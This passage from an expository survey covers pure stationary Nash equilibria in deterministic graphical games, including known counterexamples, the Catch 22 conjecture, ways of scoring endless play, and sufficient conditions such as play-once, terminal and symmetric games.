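One approach was to look for games with no improvement cycles, since such games must have an equilibrium. *Perfect-Information Games with Cycles* (Andersson, 2009) studies improvement cycles for this reason. *On acyclicity of games with cycles* (Anderson, Gurvich and Hansen, 2009) allows only certain kinds of profitable change and determines when these can form a cycle, both for two players and for graphs without cycles. Its examples show that such cycles are impossible in essentially no other cases. This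 did not show that any game lacked an equilibrium, but it left little hope of proving the conjecture this way. Boros and colleagues later noted that improvement cycles can occur even in games where each player controls one position and ranks endless play last, although these games always have an equilibrium.

*On Nash-solvability in pure stationary strategies of the deterministic n-person games* (Gurvich and Oudalov, 2014) gave the first counterexample to the 2003 conjecture, a three-player game with positive move costs and no pure equilibrium. The paper listed the question about games without move costs as open. Gurvich and Oudalov answered it the same year with a four-player game, which *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (Gurvich and Oudalov, 2018) describes in full.

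The four-player game has five terminals and eight positions where a player chooses. Its only cycle passes through five of these positions, each with an arrow to a different terminal. Players 1 and 2 control the other three positions, which come before the cycle. As in the smaller game, moves there influence where the token enters the cycle, and it can enter at any of the five positions. The four players have 6, 8, 4 and 2 strategies, which makes 384 profiles. Gurvich and Oudalov printed the outcome of each profile and marked the players who could improve on it. They remarked that checking the table is not difficult "although time consuming".

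They left open whether three players would be enough and whether the number of terminals could be reduced from five to four. They took it as known that three terminals were too few, but the result they relied on was about terminal games, in which every player likes endless play least. The three-player game has only three terminals, so it settled both questions. It is not a terminal game, because players 1 and 3 prefer endless play to some of the terminals. They also asked whether a terminal game can lack a pure equilibrium, which is covered in the section "Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium with three or more players".

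### How the search worked

Boros and colleagues found the smaller game with a computer search that started from a fact about games with a single cycle. The positions on the cycle and all those reachable from them form one part of such a game. If some profile on this part is an equilibrium from every position in it, the whole game has a pure equilibrium.

They state this without proof, but the argument is short. We fix that profile and treat each position in the part as a terminal, with the outcome the profile leads to from there. The rest of the graph has no cycles, so backward induction can supply the remaining moves, and it ensures that no player gains by deviating before the token enters the part. Once inside, the token never leaves, and the profile there is an equilibrium from wherever the token entered, so no player gains by deviating there either.

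So in a counterexample with one cycle, this part cannot have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies. Small games without one were already known, including the game on *w* and *z*, so the search could start from them. But lacking such an equilibrium is not enough to make a game a counterexample, and the game on *w* and *z* becomes one only when the earlier moves at *s* and *v* are added.

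For a given graph, a program must also find rankings that leave no equilibrium. Butyrin and colleagues explain how to do this without trying every ranking. For each player and each pair of outcomes, a yes-or-no variable records which one the player prefers. With three players and four outcomes, there are 18 variables. One group of conditions prevents a player from preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. This is enough to make each player's preferences a ranking, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. The other conditions, one for each profile, require some player to have a profitable change. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the conditions at once, then either finds suitable rankings or proves that none exist. The number of conditions can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

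The three-player game is small enough to solve by hand in this way. Suppose we know the graph but not the rankings, and go through the table of profiles:

- In profile 10, only player 3 can change the outcome, from *a3* to *c*. Player 3 must therefore prefer *c* to *a3*.
- In profile 9, player 3 could change *c* to *a3* but does not want to. Player 2 could change it to *a2*, and so must prefer *a2* to *c*.
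- In profile 3, only player 2 can change the outcome, from *a2* to *c* or *a1*. Player 2 must therefore prefer *a1* to *a2*.
- In profile 11, player 2 could change *a2* to *c* but does not want to. Player 3 could change it to *a3*, and so must prefer *a3* to *a2*.

Profiles 5, 7 and 16 then require player 1 to rank *c* and *a2* above *a1*, and *a1* above *a3*. Profile 8 requires player 2 to rank *a3* above *a1*. Player 1 may rank *a2* and *c* in either order, and player 3 may rank *a1* anywhere, because player 3 can never cause or prevent *a1* by switching. So on this graph, only 2 × 4 = 8 of the 13,824 combinations of strict rankings give a game with no pure equilibrium. The rankings that Boros and colleagues give, in which player 3 puts *a1* above *a3*, cover four of the eight. Butyrin and colleagues describe deterministic graphical games without a pure equilibrium as "sparse".

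### How small a counterexample can be

A counterexample needs at least three players. It became clear only later that none can have fewer positions with a choice, or fewer profiles, than this one. Boros and colleagues called their game "almost play-once" because only player 2 has more than one position. At the time, nobody knew whether a game in which each player controls one position must have a pure equilibrium. Boros and colleagues proved in 2025 that it must.

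Positions with only one outgoing arrow make no difference, since we can give each one to an extra player who has nothing to decide. So in any counterexample, some player must have a real choice at two or more positions, and therefore at least four strategies. At least two other players must also have a real choice, or it would in effect be a two-player game. Every counterexample therefore has at least four positions with a choice and at least 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles, exactly as many as the three-player game has.

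The number of terminals is less certain. One is too few for a counterexample. The only outcomes are then that terminal and *c*, so the players split into those who prefer the terminal and those who prefer *c*. Since these games are tight, one group can force the outcome it prefers. If it does, its members have no reason to switch, and nobody in the other group can change the outcome, so the result is an equilibrium. Three terminals are enough, as the game shows, but Boros and colleagues left open whether two would be.

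## How endless play is scored, and the counterexamples this allows

So far, all endless plays have counted as the same outcome. Under that rule, every two-player game has a pure equilibrium, but some three-player games do not. It is just as natural to score endless plays differently. Two governments, for example, may think it much worse for their talks to stall over a border than over fishing quotas. If the scoring separates such cases, games without a pure equilibrium are easier to find, and under one rule even some two-player games have none.

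### Four ways to score a play

The simplest rule, used up to now, assigns the outcome *c* to every endless play. Gurvich's *Backward induction in presence of cycles* introduced a finer rule based on strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of positions each of which can be reached from all the others. Every cycle lies inside one component, so an endless play with stationary strategies eventually stays in a single component, and that component is its outcome. Gurvich interprets the components as issues in a negotiation. When the parties settle one issue they move on to another, and if they never settle it, the outcome depends only on which issue it was.

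A still finer rule makes every cycle a separate outcome. Two endless plays are then the same only if they repeat the same circuit.

The last rule gives each arrow a cost for each player. If a play ends at a terminal, each player's total cost is the sum of their costs along the route, and each player wants to minimize their own total. If all the costs are positive, endless play has infinite total cost for every player. Endless plays then count as equal again, but two routes to the same terminal can have different total costs.

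| Scoring | Is there always a pure equilibrium with two players? | With three players? |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome for all endless play | Yes | No |
| One outcome for each component | Yes | No |
| One outcome for each cycle | No | No |
| Positive costs added along the arrows | Yes | No |

### Why splitting outcomes never helps

The first three rules form a sequence. Merging all cycles in the same component turns cycle scoring into component scoring, and then merging the endless outcomes of all components gives the single outcome *c*. Merging can create a pure equilibrium, but if a graph has one for all preferences before merging, it still has one for all preferences afterward.

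Suppose a game has no pure equilibrium when all endless plays count as a single outcome *c*. If we now split *c* into several outcomes and every player ranks each of them exactly where *c* was, the players compare any two profiles as before, so there is still no equilibrium. Breaking the ties among the new outcomes never creates an equilibrium, so we can break them in any way. The finer scoring therefore has a counterexample on the same graph. The same argument works for any other merging of outcomes.

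This statement is about all preferences on a graph, not about each individual game. Suppose a game has an equilibrium that ends at terminal *a*, and one player could switch to a cycle they like less than *a*. If we merge that cycle with another that the player likes more than *a*, and rank the merged outcome above *a*, the player will switch and the equilibrium is lost.

The seven-position game from the previous section has only one cycle, so the first three rules score it identically and it is a counterexample under all three.

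### One outcome for each cycle: matching pennies again

With a separate outcome for each cycle, a graph with two positions and no terminals is enough for a counterexample. Player 1 controls *s* and player 2 controls *v*. Two arrows, which we can call heads and tails, lead from *s* to *v*, and two more with the same names lead back. A stationary strategy picks one arrow and uses it every time, so each player has two strategies and the token repeats one of four cycles:

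| | Player 2 returns by heads | Player 2 returns by tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves by heads** | heads–heads | heads–tails |
| **Player 1 leaves by tails** | tails–heads | tails–tails |

If player 1 prefers the two cycles in which the names match and player 2 prefers the other two, the game is matching pennies. Butyrin and colleagues use this graph to show how rarely a pure equilibrium is guaranteed under cycle scoring, even for two players with opposed interests.

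Taking turns does not help player 2 here, because both arrows lead to *v*, where a stationary strategy allows only one reply. It helped when the coins were laid down one after the other because heads and tails led to different positions. We can eliminate the parallel arrows without changing anyone's choices by putting an extra position with a single outgoing arrow in the middle of each one.

As in the original matching pennies, the game form is not tight, so the two-player proof does not apply.

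Some graphs do have a pure equilibrium under this rule, whatever the players' preferences. *Nash-solvable bidirected cyclic two-person game forms* (Boros, Gurvich and colleagues, 2008) determines which ones do among two-player graphs where every move between non-terminal positions can be reversed. It derives the answer from the equivalence between tightness and Nash-solvability. No such criterion is known for graphs with one-way moves.

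### One outcome for each component: two players are still safe

The two-player guarantee still holds under component scoring. Once the token leaves a component, it can never return, so we can work backwards through the components, as in backward induction.

Suppose every outcome is a win for either Alice or Bob. We take a component whose exits all lead to positions whose winner we already know. If endless play inside the component is a win for Alice, Bob can win only by forcing the token out to a position from which he wins. The forcing procedure from the two-player section finds all the positions where he can do this, and Alice wins from the rest. If endless play there is a win for Bob, we exchange their roles. Repeating this for each component determines the winner from every position. The game form is therefore tight, and the argument with the piles finds a pure equilibrium for any preferences.

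### How much the players must like endless play

In the seven-position game, players 1 and 3 both prefer endless play to most of the terminals, which raises the question of whether a counterexample needs such preferences.

The rank vector records, for each player, how many terminals the player ranks below at least one endless outcome. In the seven-position game, player 1 ranks *a1* and *a3* below *c*, player 2 ranks nothing below *c*, and player 3 ranks *a2* and *a3* below *c*, so the rank vector is (2, 0, 2). This assumes that player 1 prefers *a2* to *c* and player 3 prefers *a1* to *c*. If either of them ranks *c* first, their entry rises to 3.

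Gurvich (2021) reported in *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person deterministic graphical games; Catch 22* that every counterexample found by computer had at least two players with an entry of 2 or more. Gurvich's "Catch 22" conjecture is that this is true of every game without a pure equilibrium, whether the game has a single endless outcome or one outcome per component.

The component version is the stronger claim. If a game with a single endless outcome violated the conjecture, we could split *c* into components and keep the new outcomes next to each other in every ranking. The rank vector would stay the same and there would still be no equilibrium, so the component version would fail too. But a failure of the component version does not settle whether the single-outcome version holds.

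### The 2024 counterexample

Butyrin and colleagues disproved the component version with a three-player game that has two terminals and three endless outcomes. The token can circulate between *u1* and *u2* (outcome *c1*), between *v1* and *v2* (*c2*), or between *w1* and *w2* (*c3*). It can move from the first pair to the second and from the second to the third, but never back.

| Player | Moves | Ranking of outcomes |
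|---|---|---|
| 1 | at *s*, where play starts: to *u2*, *v1* or *w1*; at *u1*: to *u2* or *v1*; at *v1*: to *v2* or *w1* | *a2* > *c3* > *c2* > *a1* > *c1* |
| 2 | at *u2*: to *u1* or *v2*; at *w1*: to *w2* or *a1* | *c3* > *a1* > *c2* > *c1* > *a2* |
| 3 | at *v2*: to *v1* or *w2*; at *w2*: to *w1* or *a2* | *a1* > *c2* > *a2* > *c1* > *c3* |

Player 1 has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 strategies and the others have four each, so the full table has 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 profiles. Butyrin and colleagues list them all, but we can also rule out an equilibrium by taking the five outcomes in turn:

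- **Outcome *c1*.** Player 1 likes this least and can avoid it by moving from *s* to *w1*.
- **Outcome *c3*.** Player 3 likes this least and can end the game at *a2* instead.
- **Outcome *a1*.** If player 3 plans to move from *w2* to *w1*, player 2 gains by moving from *w1* to *w2*, which gives *c3*. If player 3 plans to end at *a2*, player 1 gains by sending the token through *v1* to *v2*. From there player 3's plan leads to *c2* or *a2*, and player 1 prefers both to *a1*.
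- **Outcome *c2*.** If player 2 plans to move from *w1* to *w2*, player 1 gains by going straight to *w1*, which gives *c3* or *a2*. If player 2 plans to end at *a1*, player 3 gains by sending the token through *w2* to *w1*.
- **Outcome *a2*.** If the token came through *w1*, player 2 gains by ending the game at *a1*. Otherwise it came from *v2*. If player 1 plans to move from *v1* to *v2*, player 3 gains by sending the token back to *v1*, which gives *c2*. If player 1 plans to move from *v1* to *w1*, the token must have reached *v2* from *u2*. Player 2 then gains by moving to *u1* instead and planning to end at *a1*, because the result is *c1* or *a1*.

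The rank vector is (1, 2, 1) because player 1 ranks only *a1* below some endless outcome, player 2 ranks both terminals below *c3*, and player 3 ranks only *a2* below some endless outcome. Only one entry is as high as 2, which contradicts the conjecture.

A smaller part of this game is enough for a counterexample. If play starts at *v1*, the token never visits *u1* or *u2*, and the same reasoning rules out the four remaining outcomes. The smaller game has four positions with a choice and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 profiles, as in the seven-position game, but only two terminals. The rank vector is still (1, 2, 1).

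If we merge the three endless outcomes into one, the full game gains an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 moves from *s* to *u2* and everyone plans to keep the token circulating within each pair. Player 1 can move the token to a different pair, player 2 can move it from the first pair to the second, and player 3 never gets to move. None of them can reach a terminal alone, so after merging no one can change the outcome.

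### One terminal and one player

Butyrin and colleagues also describe a general construction that lowers the rank vector even further. In the seven-position game, it turns each terminal into a position controlled by player 3, with one arrow that loops back to the same position and another that leads to a new terminal *e*. The players rank staying on a loop forever as they ranked the old terminal it replaces. Player 3 likes *e* least, while players 1 and 2 like it best.

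This game has no pure equilibrium either. If play ends at *e*, player 3 gains by staying on the loops. Otherwise, the result matches an outcome of the old game, where some player could gain by switching strategies. If that player is player 3, they can gain here by making the same switch and planning to stay on the loops. If it is player 1 or 2, the switch leads either to the outcome they wanted or to *e*, which they like even better.

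Players 1 and 2 now prefer the only terminal to every endless outcome, while player 3 ranks it below some endless outcome. The rank vector is (0, 0, 1), so this construction also refutes the component version of the conjecture. It does not affect the single-outcome version, because merging all endless plays leaves only *e* and *c*, and a game with one terminal and one endless outcome always has a pure equilibrium.

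In 2025, Boros and colleagues still listed the single-outcome version of Catch 22 as open. It is also open, under either scoring rule, whether a rank vector of all zeros guarantees a pure equilibrium (see "Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium with three or more players"). We also don't know whether their theorem about games in which each player controls one position extends to component scoring.

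### Costs along the arrows

Games with added costs, also called shortest-path games, do not fit into the sequence of finer and finer rules because the costs restrict how players can rank the outcomes.

Suppose player 1 moves the token from *s* to *v* along one of two arrows, and player 2 then moves it to the only terminal along one of two others. Player 1's cost is the sum of two numbers, one for each arrow taken, and player 1 controls only the first. One of player 1's arrows therefore costs player 1 no more than the other, whatever player 2 does. The same is true for player 2, so there is a pure equilibrium. If the players could rank the four routes freely, this could be matching pennies again, which has no pure equilibrium, even though the graph has no cycle.

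The form of this small game is not tight, which Gurvich and Naumova note is typical of shortest-path games even with two players. The argument with the piles therefore does not apply, and any proof that an equilibrium exists must use how costs add up.

Some arrows may have negative costs, as long as the total cost of every cycle is positive for every player. Gurvich (2021), in *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person shortest path games; bi-shortest path conjecture*, explains this with a method from Tibor Gallai. We first join all the terminals into one, which doesn't change the cost of any route because the costs are on the arrows. For each player, we then attach a number to every position, and to each arrow's cost we add the number at its start and subtract the number at its end. Suppose moving from *x* to *y* costs a player 3, and moving back costs −1. With 0 at *x* and 2 at *y*, both costs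 become 1. The numbers cancel around every cycle, and they change the cost of every complete route by the same amount, so the player's preferences stay the same. If all cycles have positive totals, we can always find numbers that make every arrow's cost positive.

Positive costs do not guarantee a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in three-player games, as Gurvich and Oudalov showed with their counterexample in *On Nash-solvability in pure stationary strategies of the deterministic n-person games*. They built it by adding earlier moves to a game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The search for the seven-position game used the same method.

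Their game did not settle the question about terminal games, in which every player likes endless play least. Boros, Franciosa and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic n-person shortest path and terminal games on symmetric digraphs*, show how to turn a terminal game into one with positive costs. They put a tiny cost on every ordinary move and a larger cost on each move to a terminal, depending on how much the player dislikes that terminal. The costs of ordinary moves are too small to reverse any preference between terminals, so a terminal game without a pure equilibrium would produce a positive-cost game without one. The reverse does not follow, because players in a positive-cost game may also care about the route.

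### Two players with positive costs

The same search method never produced a two-player counterexample. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues explained why in *Two-person Positive Shortest Path Games Have Nash Equilibria in Pure Stationary Strategies* (2024). They proved that every finite two-player game with positive costs has a pure equilibrium, and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. The result still holds if, at each position, one player blocks some of the arrows and the other chooses among the rest.

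The equilibrium may be one in which play never ends. Suppose player 1 can keep the token at *s* or pass it to *v*, and player 2 can send it back to *s* or on to a terminal. If player 1 plans to keep it and player 2 plans to send it back, neither can reach the terminal by changing only their own plan, so this is an equilibrium, although each player's cost is infinite. In a better equilibrium, player 1 passes the token to *v* and player 2 sends it to the terminal. Boros and colleagues conjecture that an equilibrium ending at a terminal exists whenever some route leads to one. They proved this for games in which at least one player can guarantee reaching a terminal, but it remains open for games in which each player can prevent it.

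The condition that costs are positive matters. When some costs are zero or negative, endless play is scored as costing a player plus infinity, zero or minus infinity, depending on whether its total cost to that player is positive, zero or negative. Under this rule, some two-player games with some negative costs have no pure equilibrium. Another such game has no negative costs, but it has cycles on which every move costs one of the players zero.

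Positive costs do not guarantee a pure equilibrium if we score endless play by its average cost per move instead of its total. Gurvich and Naumova describe a two-player counterexample in which each player controls three positions and can move from each of them to any of the other player's three. Players with exactly opposed interests always have a pure equilibrium under average scoring, but unlike the guarantee for tight game forms, this one does not extend to all pairs of players. Adding the same large number to the cost of each arrow makes every cost in the counterexample positive, but it raises every average by the same amount and so leaves the players' preferences unchanged.

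## Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium with three or more players

The seven-position game has no pure equilibrium, but any one of three small changes gives it one: assigning *w* to a fourth player, lowering endless play in player 3's ranking, or adding an arrow from *w* back to *v*. Each change suggests a general condition that guarantees a pure equilibrium for any number of players. From here on, all endless plays again count as the single outcome *c*, except where moves have costs.

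### Following a shortest path

The easiest case is a game that is both play-once, meaning each player controls exactly one position, and terminal, meaning every player prefers every terminal to endless play. Boros and Gurvich proved in 2003 that such a game has a pure equilibrium. Later proofs by Butyrin et al. and Boros et al. are much shorter and build the equilibrium around a shortest path.

If the token cannot reach any terminal from the start, every profile leads to *c* and is an equilibrium. As in backward induction, we can treat a position with only terminal moves as the best terminal its owner can choose. We can therefore assume that some terminal is reachable from the start and that every position has at least one non-terminal move, meaning an arrow that does not end at a terminal.

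Take a shortest path from the start to a terminal, and let the player at its last position choose the best terminal available there. The other players on the path follow it, and everyone off the path chooses a non-terminal move. No player gains by switching:

- A player earlier on the path cannot move straight to a terminal, because the path would not be the shortest. If this player leaves the path, the token either rejoins it further on and ends at the same terminal, or never stops.
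- The player at the last position can choose another terminal, which is no better, or a non-terminal move. Nobody else's arrow leads to a terminal, so the non-terminal move results in endless play.

The seven-position game has two shortest paths, one through *v* to *a1* and one through *z* to *a3*. The recipe turns them into profiles 5 and 10 in the table of sixteen. In profile 5, player 1 leaves the path because they prefer *c* to *a1*, and in profile 10, player 3 leaves because they prefer *c* to *a3*. If both players ranked endless play last, both profiles would be equilibria.

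### One position for each player

The second condition is unnecessary for play-once games. Boros and colleagues proved in 2025 that every play-once game has a pure equilibrium, no matter where the players rank *c*.

We can simplify the game as before and also keep only the best terminal move at each position, since the position's owner would never need the others. A position is a stopping position if its owner has a terminal move and prefers that terminal to endless play. Let *W* be the set of positions that the token can reach from the start without visiting a stopping position, so *W* is empty if the start is a stopping position.

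Suppose *W* contains a cycle. The players on a route to the cycle send the token there, the players on the cycle keep it moving around the cycle, and everyone else chooses a non-terminal move. Nobody on the route or the cycle owns a stopping position, so none of them would rather end the game themselves. Each controls only one arrow, so they cannot reach a terminal through another position. The profile is therefore an equilibrium with outcome *c*.

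Now suppose *W* has no cycle. The proof constructs an equilibrium that ends at a terminal:

1. Let *Q* contain every position outside *W* from which the token can reach a cycle while avoiding *W* and all stopping positions. The players in *Q* plan to keep the token in *Q* for ever. Only stopping positions have arrows into *Q*.
2. Outside *Q*, every cycle passes through a stopping position. Remove arrows that leave stopping positions until no cycle remains, but remove no more than necessary, so that putting any one of them back would create a cycle.
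3. Run backward induction on what is left. Play ends at some terminal *t*.
4. Redirect every position off the path of play that still has a route to *t*, so that it sends the token along such a route.

A player on the path of play can now switch in three ways. The first is to use an arrow that survived step 2, which leads to *t* again or to an outcome that backward induction has already shown to be no better. The second is to use a removed arrow, which leads to a position from which the token can get back to that player, and therefore also to *t*. After step 4, the token either goes on from there to *t* or returns to the player and circulates for ever. The third is to use an arrow into *Q*, which also leads to endless play. In the last two cases the player owns a stopping position, so they prefer their own terminal move to endless play. Backward induction has already given them something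 at least as good as that move, so they have no reason to switch.

In the ring of housemates from the first section, everyone would rather clean than leave the kitchen dirty, so all three positions are stopping positions. Removing any one of the three passing arrows breaks the ring. The housemate who can no longer pass has to clean, and the other two pass. Each of the three removals produces a different one of the ring's three equilibria.

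Step 4 changes nothing in the ring, but it is necessary in other games. Suppose Ann can end a game at *a* or pass to Bob, who can end it at *b* or pass back. Both like *b* best and endless play least. If we remove Ann's passing arrow, backward induction has Ann choose *a* and Bob choose *b*, but Ann would then gain by passing. Step 4 makes Bob pass back, so Ann has no reason to pass. The result is an equilibrium, although both would prefer *b*.

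The equilibrium in the theorem need not end at a terminal. If each housemate would rather leave the kitchen dirty than clean it, the ring has no stopping positions and the job circulates for ever. No other profile is an equilibrium, because whoever cleans would rather pass. Boros and colleagues show with a ring of three positions that this can happen even if each player ranks *c* above only one terminal.

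The proof covers only changes to one arrow at a time, so it fails if any player controls two positions. Profile 8 of the seven-position game shows that giving one player one extra position is enough to lose the guarantee.

### When everyone likes endless play least

Boros and colleagues proved that a terminal game, in which a player may control many positions, has a pure equilibrium if it has at most three terminals. If the token can reach a terminal from the start, at least one such equilibrium ends at a terminal.

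The proof supposes that this second statement is false and takes a smallest counterexample, with as few positions as possible and then as few arrows as possible. Every smaller game of the same kind in which a terminal is within reach must then have an equilibrium that ends at a terminal. This rules out several features of the smallest counterexample:

- **A position with no route to a terminal.** We could delete all such positions and find an equilibrium for the rest. Putting them back would tempt nobody, because moving to one of them means endless play.
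- **A position with only one arrow, or with only terminal moves.** We could merge the first kind with the next position, and delete all but the owner's best move at the second.
- **A move to the owner's best terminal.** We could delete the other arrows at that position. If the owner can bring the token there, they can already get their best outcome. If they cannot, the deleted arrows are of no use to them.
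- **A move to the owner's worst terminal.** We could delete it, because the smaller game has an equilibrium that ends at a terminal, and the deleted move leads to nothing better. (If it was the only way to reach any terminal, sending the token there is an equilibrium, since everyone prefers it to endless play.)

With three terminals, every remaining terminal move leads to its owner's second choice. We take one of these moves, from a position *u* to a terminal *b*, and delete the other moves from *u*. The smaller game has an equilibrium that ends at a terminal, and only the owner of *u* could gain when we restore them.

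Suppose the equilibrium ends at a terminal other than *b*. If the owner cannot bring the token to *u*, the extra arrows don't help them. If the owner can, they could have reached *b* but did not prefer it, so they already have their best terminal.

Suppose instead that it ends at *b*. The owner could then gain only by reaching their best terminal. They have no move to it themselves, so another player's arrow would have to lead there. To prevent this, we first redirect every arrow that leads to a terminal other than *b* so that it has a non-terminal destination.

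The redirected profile is still an equilibrium of the smaller game. To gain now, a player would have to send the token through a redirected arrow. Before the change, they could have used that arrow to reach a terminal that they did not prefer to *b*. With only three terminals, anything they prefer to *b* must be their best. They would have to make the last move to it themselves, and no player has a move to their own best terminal. So the owner of *u* cannot gain from the restored arrows either, and the supposed counterexample has an equilibrium.

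With four terminals, two steps of this reasoning fail. Moves to second-best and third-best terminals can both remain after the deletions, and a terminal that a player prefers to *b* is not necessarily that player's best.

An earlier proof of the three-terminal case, in Boros and Rand's *Terminal games with 3 terminals have proper Nash equilibria* (2009), failed. They used induction on the number of players. They fixed a strategy for one player that avoids that player's worst terminal wherever the player can force this. They then contracted the chosen arrows to get a game with one fewer player, took an equilibrium of that game and redirected some of its arrows. In 2016, Boros and colleagues reported that he and Rand had found a flaw and that the case was open again.

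At least one step does not hold as written, because redirecting arrows is safe only if no player can move directly to their best terminal, and contraction can create such a move. If player 1 can move to a position from which the fixed player goes to *a*, then after contraction player 1 can move directly to *a*, which may be player 1's best terminal. The 2025 proof redirects arrows only after deleting some, and deletion creates no new moves.

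An earlier proof about games with cycles had also failed. Boros and Rand mention a 2000 paper by Boliac, Lozovanu and Solomon, which claimed that every game with costs added along the arrows has a pure equilibrium. Boros and Gurvich showed in 2003 that the proof was wrong, and Gurvich and Oudalov later disproved the claim itself with a three-player game.

The seven-position game has exactly three terminals, so it lacks an equilibrium only because of where its players rank *c*. If player 3 ranked *c* below *a3*, profile 10 would be an equilibrium, even if player 1's ranking stayed the same. The Catch 22 conjecture concerns how far the terminal condition can be relaxed in general (see "How endless play is scored, and the counterexamples this allows").

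### Graphs with reversible moves

A graph is symmetric if every move between non-terminal positions can be reversed. Boros and colleagues proved that every deterministic graphical game on such a graph has a pure equilibrium. The theorem allows any number of players, positions and terminals, and any rankings.

The proof first merges neighbouring positions that belong to the same player, since that player can move the token freely among them. Every move between two different non-terminal positions now passes the token to another player, who can send it straight back. Let Ann own the start *s*. (If she can keep the token there by herself, *s* counts as its own neighbour.)

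- **Ann has no terminal move, and neither does some neighbour *x*.** All of *s*'s neighbours plan to return the token to *s*, and *x*'s other neighbours plan to return it to *x*. The token goes back and forth between *s* and *x*. The owners of these two positions can change the route but cannot end the game.
- **Ann has no terminal move, but all her neighbours do.** Each neighbour has a favourite among the terminals they can move to. Ann picks the neighbour *x*, owned by Bob, whose favourite she likes best. If Bob prefers this terminal to endless play, he ends the game there. The positions next to *x* plan to send the token back, so Bob gains nothing by passing it on, and Ann's other moves lead to *x* again or to terminals she likes no better. If Bob prefers endless play, the token goes back and forth as in the first case.
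- **Ann has both terminal and non-terminal moves.** We ignore the terminal moves and find an equilibrium as above. Ann then compares its outcome with her best terminal move and takes the better one.
- **Ann has only terminal moves.** She picks the best.

To make the seven-position game symmetric, we would have to add arrows from *v* and *z* to *s* and from *w* to *v*. With the original rankings, adding only the arrow from *w* to *v* is enough to give the game a pure equilibrium. Suppose player 1 moves to *v*, player 2 ends the game there at *a1* and plans to move from *w* to *v*, and player 3 plans to move from *z* to *w*. If player 1 switches to *z*, the token travels through *w* to *v* and still ends at *a1*. If player 2 switches, the only other possible results are *a2* and endless play, and player 2 likes both less than *a1*. In the original game, player 2 could not send the token from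 *w* back to *a1*.

The same paper proves that symmetric games in which positive costs are summed along the arrows have a pure equilibrium for any number of players. In this equilibrium, the token follows a route to a terminal that passes from one player to another as few times as possible and that no player can shorten alone. From positions next to the route, players return the token as close to the start of the route as they can, so no player gains by leaving it. Symmetry and positive costs both matter, because Gurvich and Oudalov's three-player counterexample has one-way moves, and the two-player counterexamples with zero or negative costs are on symmetric graphs.

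For two players, symmetry can also guarantee a stationary profile that is an equilibrium from every start, provided that both players like endless play least. In the proof, the players take turns switching to a reply that is best from every position. If they begin with a suitable profile, no switch worsens the result from any position for the player who controls that position, and each switch improves the result from at least one position for its controller, so the process must stop. The condition on endless play is needed. In the game on *w* and *z*, the graph is symmetric and there are two players, but player 3 likes *c* best and no profile is an equilibrium from both starts.

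### Does every terminal game have a pure equilibrium?

For terminal games with four or more terminals, nobody knows whether a pure equilibrium always exists. Boros and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that it does, and that some equilibrium ends at a terminal whenever a terminal can be reached. Boros and Rand had already stated this stronger version in 2009. No proof or counterexample appears to have followed the 2025 paper.

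Boros and Gurvich, two of its three authors, held the opposite view in 2016, when they and their coauthors on the seven-position game conjectured that some terminal game has no pure equilibrium. They based this on 16 pairs of questions about different kinds of solution. The two questions in each pair differ only in whether all players must like endless play least. Earlier work had answered both questions in 15 pairs, and the requirement never changed the answer, which was negative in 11 pairs and positive in 4. For the sixteenth pair, the seven-position game showed that the answer is negative without the requirement, and they expected the same answer with it.

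This is an argument from analogy, and the three-terminal theorem weakens it. A game with three terminals always has a pure equilibrium if every player ranks endless play last, but may not have one otherwise. So this requirement can make a difference, at least when we limit the number of terminals.

However, Butyrin and colleagues report that all attempts to construct a counterexample have failed. Attempts to disprove the single-outcome version of Catch 22 have also failed, even though that should be easier because Catch 22 is a stronger claim. But these searches can examine only fairly small games, and Boros and colleagues warned that a counterexample might have to be much larger than the seven-position game.

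By these theorems, a counterexample needs at least three players with a real choice, at least four terminals, a player who controls more than one position, and a move that cannot be reversed. Most of the deletion arguments for three terminals work for any number of terminals, so in a smallest counterexample to the stronger conjecture, no player has a move to a terminal that they rank first or last.

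If some terminal game has no pure equilibrium, then there is also one whose only equilibria are endless plays, even though every player likes endless play least. Boros and colleagues build it from two games with different players. The first is a terminal game with an endless equilibrium. For example, player 1 can keep the token at a position or pass it to player 2, who can return it or end the game. If player 1 plans to keep the token and player 2 plans to return it, neither can end the game by changing only their own plan. The second is the supposed game without an equilibrium. We replace the terminal of the first game with the start of the second, and let players 1 and 2 rank the new terminals in any order above endless play.

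Keeping the token in the first game is still an equilibrium, because neither player alone can move it to the second game. The token cannot enter the second game in any equilibrium, because the players' plans there would have to be an equilibrium of that game, and it has none. So every equilibrium of the combined game leaves the token circulating in the first game, although reaching any terminal would be better for everyone.

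The stronger conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no such game exists. If the conjecture is false, some terminal game has a reachable terminal but no equilibrium that ends at a terminal. Either that game has equilibria in which play never ends, and is itself an example, or it has no equilibrium, and we can use it to build an example.

### Improvement cycles in games that have an equilibrium

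Ruling out improvement cycles would prove the conjecture, but even games that are both terminal and play-once can have them. Improvement cycles cannot occur on a tree if each player has one position, a result Milchtaich credits to Kukushkin.

A game with three players and four terminals shows the difference. Player 1 starts at *s* and can move to *x* or *y*. Player 2 controls *x* and can end the game at *t1* or *t2*, or move to *y*. Player 3 controls *y* and can end it at *t3* or *t4*, or move to *x*. The rankings are:

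- player 1: *t2* > *t4* > *t3* > *t1* > *c*
- player 2: *t4* > *t2* > *t1* > *t3* > *c*
- player 3: *t1* > *t3* > *t4* > *t2* > *c*

Suppose player 1 moves to *x*, player 2 moves to *y* and player 3 ends the game at *t4*. Eight profitable changes lead back to this profile:

| Step | Change of strategy | Old outcome | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 3 ends at *t3* | *t4* | *t3* |
| 2 | player 2 ends at *t1* | *t3* | *t1* |
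| 3 | player 1 moves to *y* | *t1* | *t3* |
| 4 | player 3 moves to *x* | *t3* | *t1* |
| 5 | player 2 ends at *t2* | *t1* | *t2* |
| 6 | player 3 ends at *t4* | *t2* | *t4* |
| 7 | player 1 moves to *x* | *t4* | *t2* |
| 8 | player 2 moves to *y* | *t2* | *t4* |

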